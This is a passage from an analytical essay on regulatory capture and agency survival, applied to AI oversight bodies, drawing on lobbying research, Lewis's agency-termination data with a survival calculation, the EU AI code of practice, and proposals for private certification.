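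The study also could not measure whether the evidence changed anything, because many of the proposals had not led to a rule. Even when an agency mentions a comment in its response, the comment may have had little effect. Tran and colleagues cite research by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. When agencies mentioned comments from wealthy groups, they often rejected them.

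### Lobbying money and policy change

Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists tested whether the richer side usually wins. They followed 98 randomly selected issues on which people were lobbying in Washington around 2000. *Does Money Buy Power* (2007), a paper from the project, draws on more than 300 interviews and data on over 1,200 organisations.

The team compared the competing sides on each issue by lobbying budgets, campaign donations and other resources. The side with more of a given resource won between 45 and 56 percent of the time, depending on the resource, which is close to chance.

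One of the issues was a 3 percent federal tax on telephone bills, which telephone companies wanted to abolish. Nearly 100 groups, including consumer organisations, supported abolition, and nobody organised against it. In May 2000 the House voted for it with only two members opposed. The Senate ran out of time, and by the next Congress the budget surplus that had made the tax cut affordable was gone.

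Money had little visible effect partly because rich and poor groups often worked on the same side. Strong campaigns also tended to provoke equally strong responses. In 2026, for example, opponents of the AI super PACs outspent them. Defenders of the status quo had a large advantage because a proposal can fail at many points on its way through Congress.

Money may still do harm, because existing policy may already reflect earlier lobbying by wealthy groups, and a study of active disputes misses proposals that nobody dared to raise. In *["Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later]*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues return to the same 98 issues to ask whether business has gained ground since.

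Existing policy has an advantage over proposed changes, which helps opponents of a new oversight body because they only have to stop one bill. The same advantage should protect an existing body, unless the body needs new funding every year, as the Office of Technology Assessment did.

### A strict test of one claim

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires a policy shift away from a stated public interest, and proof that industry intended the shift and helped cause it. Birhane and colleagues repeat one claim that comes close to meeting this test. They write that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, drafted with industry participation, grew weaker at each stage until its protections for human rights were optional.

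The AI Act describes the public interest here, since its stated aims include a high level of protection for fundamental rights. The code also changed as the critics describe, because later drafts no longer required developers to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. This reduced developers' obligations, which presumably benefited them.

The evidence of intent is weaker. The developers' separate workshops with the code's authors do not show that they asked for this particular change.

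Nothing proves that developers caused the change. The experts may have decided on their own that discrimination belonged under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which cover hiring software. Later drafts also became firmer on outside testing, which is hard to explain if companies controlled the process. A convincing case would need developers' written requests for the change, the drafters' reasons for making it, and some sign that the drafters would otherwise have kept the original wording.

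### How often agencies end

It is easier to observe whether an agency has been closed than whether its officials think differently. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) traced 426 US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by the end of 1997. That is 59 percent, the figure given in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Lewis's article gives 62 percent, which does not match its own counts.

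Herbert Kaufman's influential 1976 study compared the government agencies of 1923 with those of 1973, so it missed any that opened and closed in between. It found few closures, in line with scholars' long-held belief that agencies almost never close.

In Lewis's estimates, an agency was about 67 percent more likely to end in a given year if the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when it was created. The risk of an agency ending was about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the presidency as when control was divided. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.

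Lewis's main analysis covers 6,477 agency-years, each being one agency existing for one year. There were 251 endings, so an agency's average risk of ending in a given year was roughly 251 ÷ 6,477, or 3.88 percent.

About 46 percent of the agency-years fell under a president of the other party. If *x* is the yearly risk under a president of the same party, then:

0.54*x* + 0.46 × 1.67*x* = 3.88 percent

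This gives a yearly risk of about 2.96 percent under a friendly president and 4.95 percent under an unfriendly one. The chance of surviving eight years, or two presidential terms, is then (1 − 0.0296)⁸, or about 79 percent, under friendly presidents and (1 − 0.0495)⁸, or about 67 percent, under unfriendly ones. The calculation assumes that the agencies are otherwise alike and that their risk stays the same as they age. Even so, it suggests that an unfriendly president is a serious danger to an agency, though most agencies survive.

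These rates may not apply to AI oversight bodies. Lewis left out agencies whose only function was to advise, although his data do include the Office of Technology Assessment. He also counted an agency as surviving if it only changed its name or moved whole into a larger one. Under his rules the US government's AI testing unit would probably count as a survivor, since it is still part of NIST. The data therefore miss losses like that unit's, in which a body keeps operating but has less say in decisions. They can also exaggerate a loss, because the government usually gives a closed agency's work to another agency.

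Party is also an imperfect measure of hostility. Under Lewis's rule, the Office of Technology Assessment faced an unfriendly president in 1995 because it began under Nixon, a Republican, and closed under Clinton, a Democrat. But the threat came from the new Republican majority in Congress, and Lewis found only weak evidence that a change of majority in the House by itself raises an agency's risk of being closed.

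Lewis's results still challenge the theory that an agency's original design largely determines its future. He argues that if politicians can close agencies this often, elaborate legal protections may not achieve much. Agencies created by statute are less likely to be closed, which suggests that some protections help, though Congress may simply use statutes for the agencies it values most.

Some agencies may close because they did their work badly, rather than because their enemies won. Carpenter and Lewis offer this explanation in *Political Learning from Rare Events*. In their account, politicians learn about an agency from its failures but hesitate to close it because replacing it is costly.

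### Limits on contact or private auditors

Scholars who worry about capture disagree about what to do. Birhane and colleagues draw on the long fight over tobacco regulation to propose measures including a clearer separation of public and private interests and binding rules on contact between government and industry. Their articles contain ten prominent cases of people moving between government and industry, and in four an official kept a stake in a company while in office.

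A strict limit on contact with companies would make AI testing difficult, because testers need to work closely with the engineers who built a model. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable, since companies know things that officials need to learn. A narrower rule could ban officials from owning shares in companies they oversee and make them publish their meetings with lobbyists, without restricting technical work.

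*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts from the opposite concern, that a powerful central regulator would itself be worth capturing. Groups other than AI companies would also try to capture it. Doctors, lawyers, teachers, banks and media companies could all lose business to AI, and each group might press the regulator for protection. The paper adds that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that keep out competitors. It proposes instead that the government license private bodies to certify developers who volunteer, and give those developers some protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

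The warning about other industries is a good one, and most discussions of AI capture neglect it. But private bodies are also vulnerable to industry influence. A developer that can choose its certifier has a reason to pick a lenient one, and Wei and colleagues include the capture of private auditors in their list of mechanisms. The office that licenses the certifiers would also become a target for lobbyists, and could resist them only if its staff knew enough to recognise a bad audit.

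Expertise matters under either plan. Dickinson argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials who know too little turn to those companies for advice. He uses this to argue against hasty regulation, but it also supports giving the government more experts of its own. Wei and colleagues favour building technical skill in government and civil society with funding that does not come from industry. NIST's long dependence on the NSA's cryptographers suggests they are right, although the stronger party in that case was another agency rather than a company.

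None of these studies tested a remedy. Six American companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, which could provide some early evidence about private oversight if the companies let others see what the auditors find.
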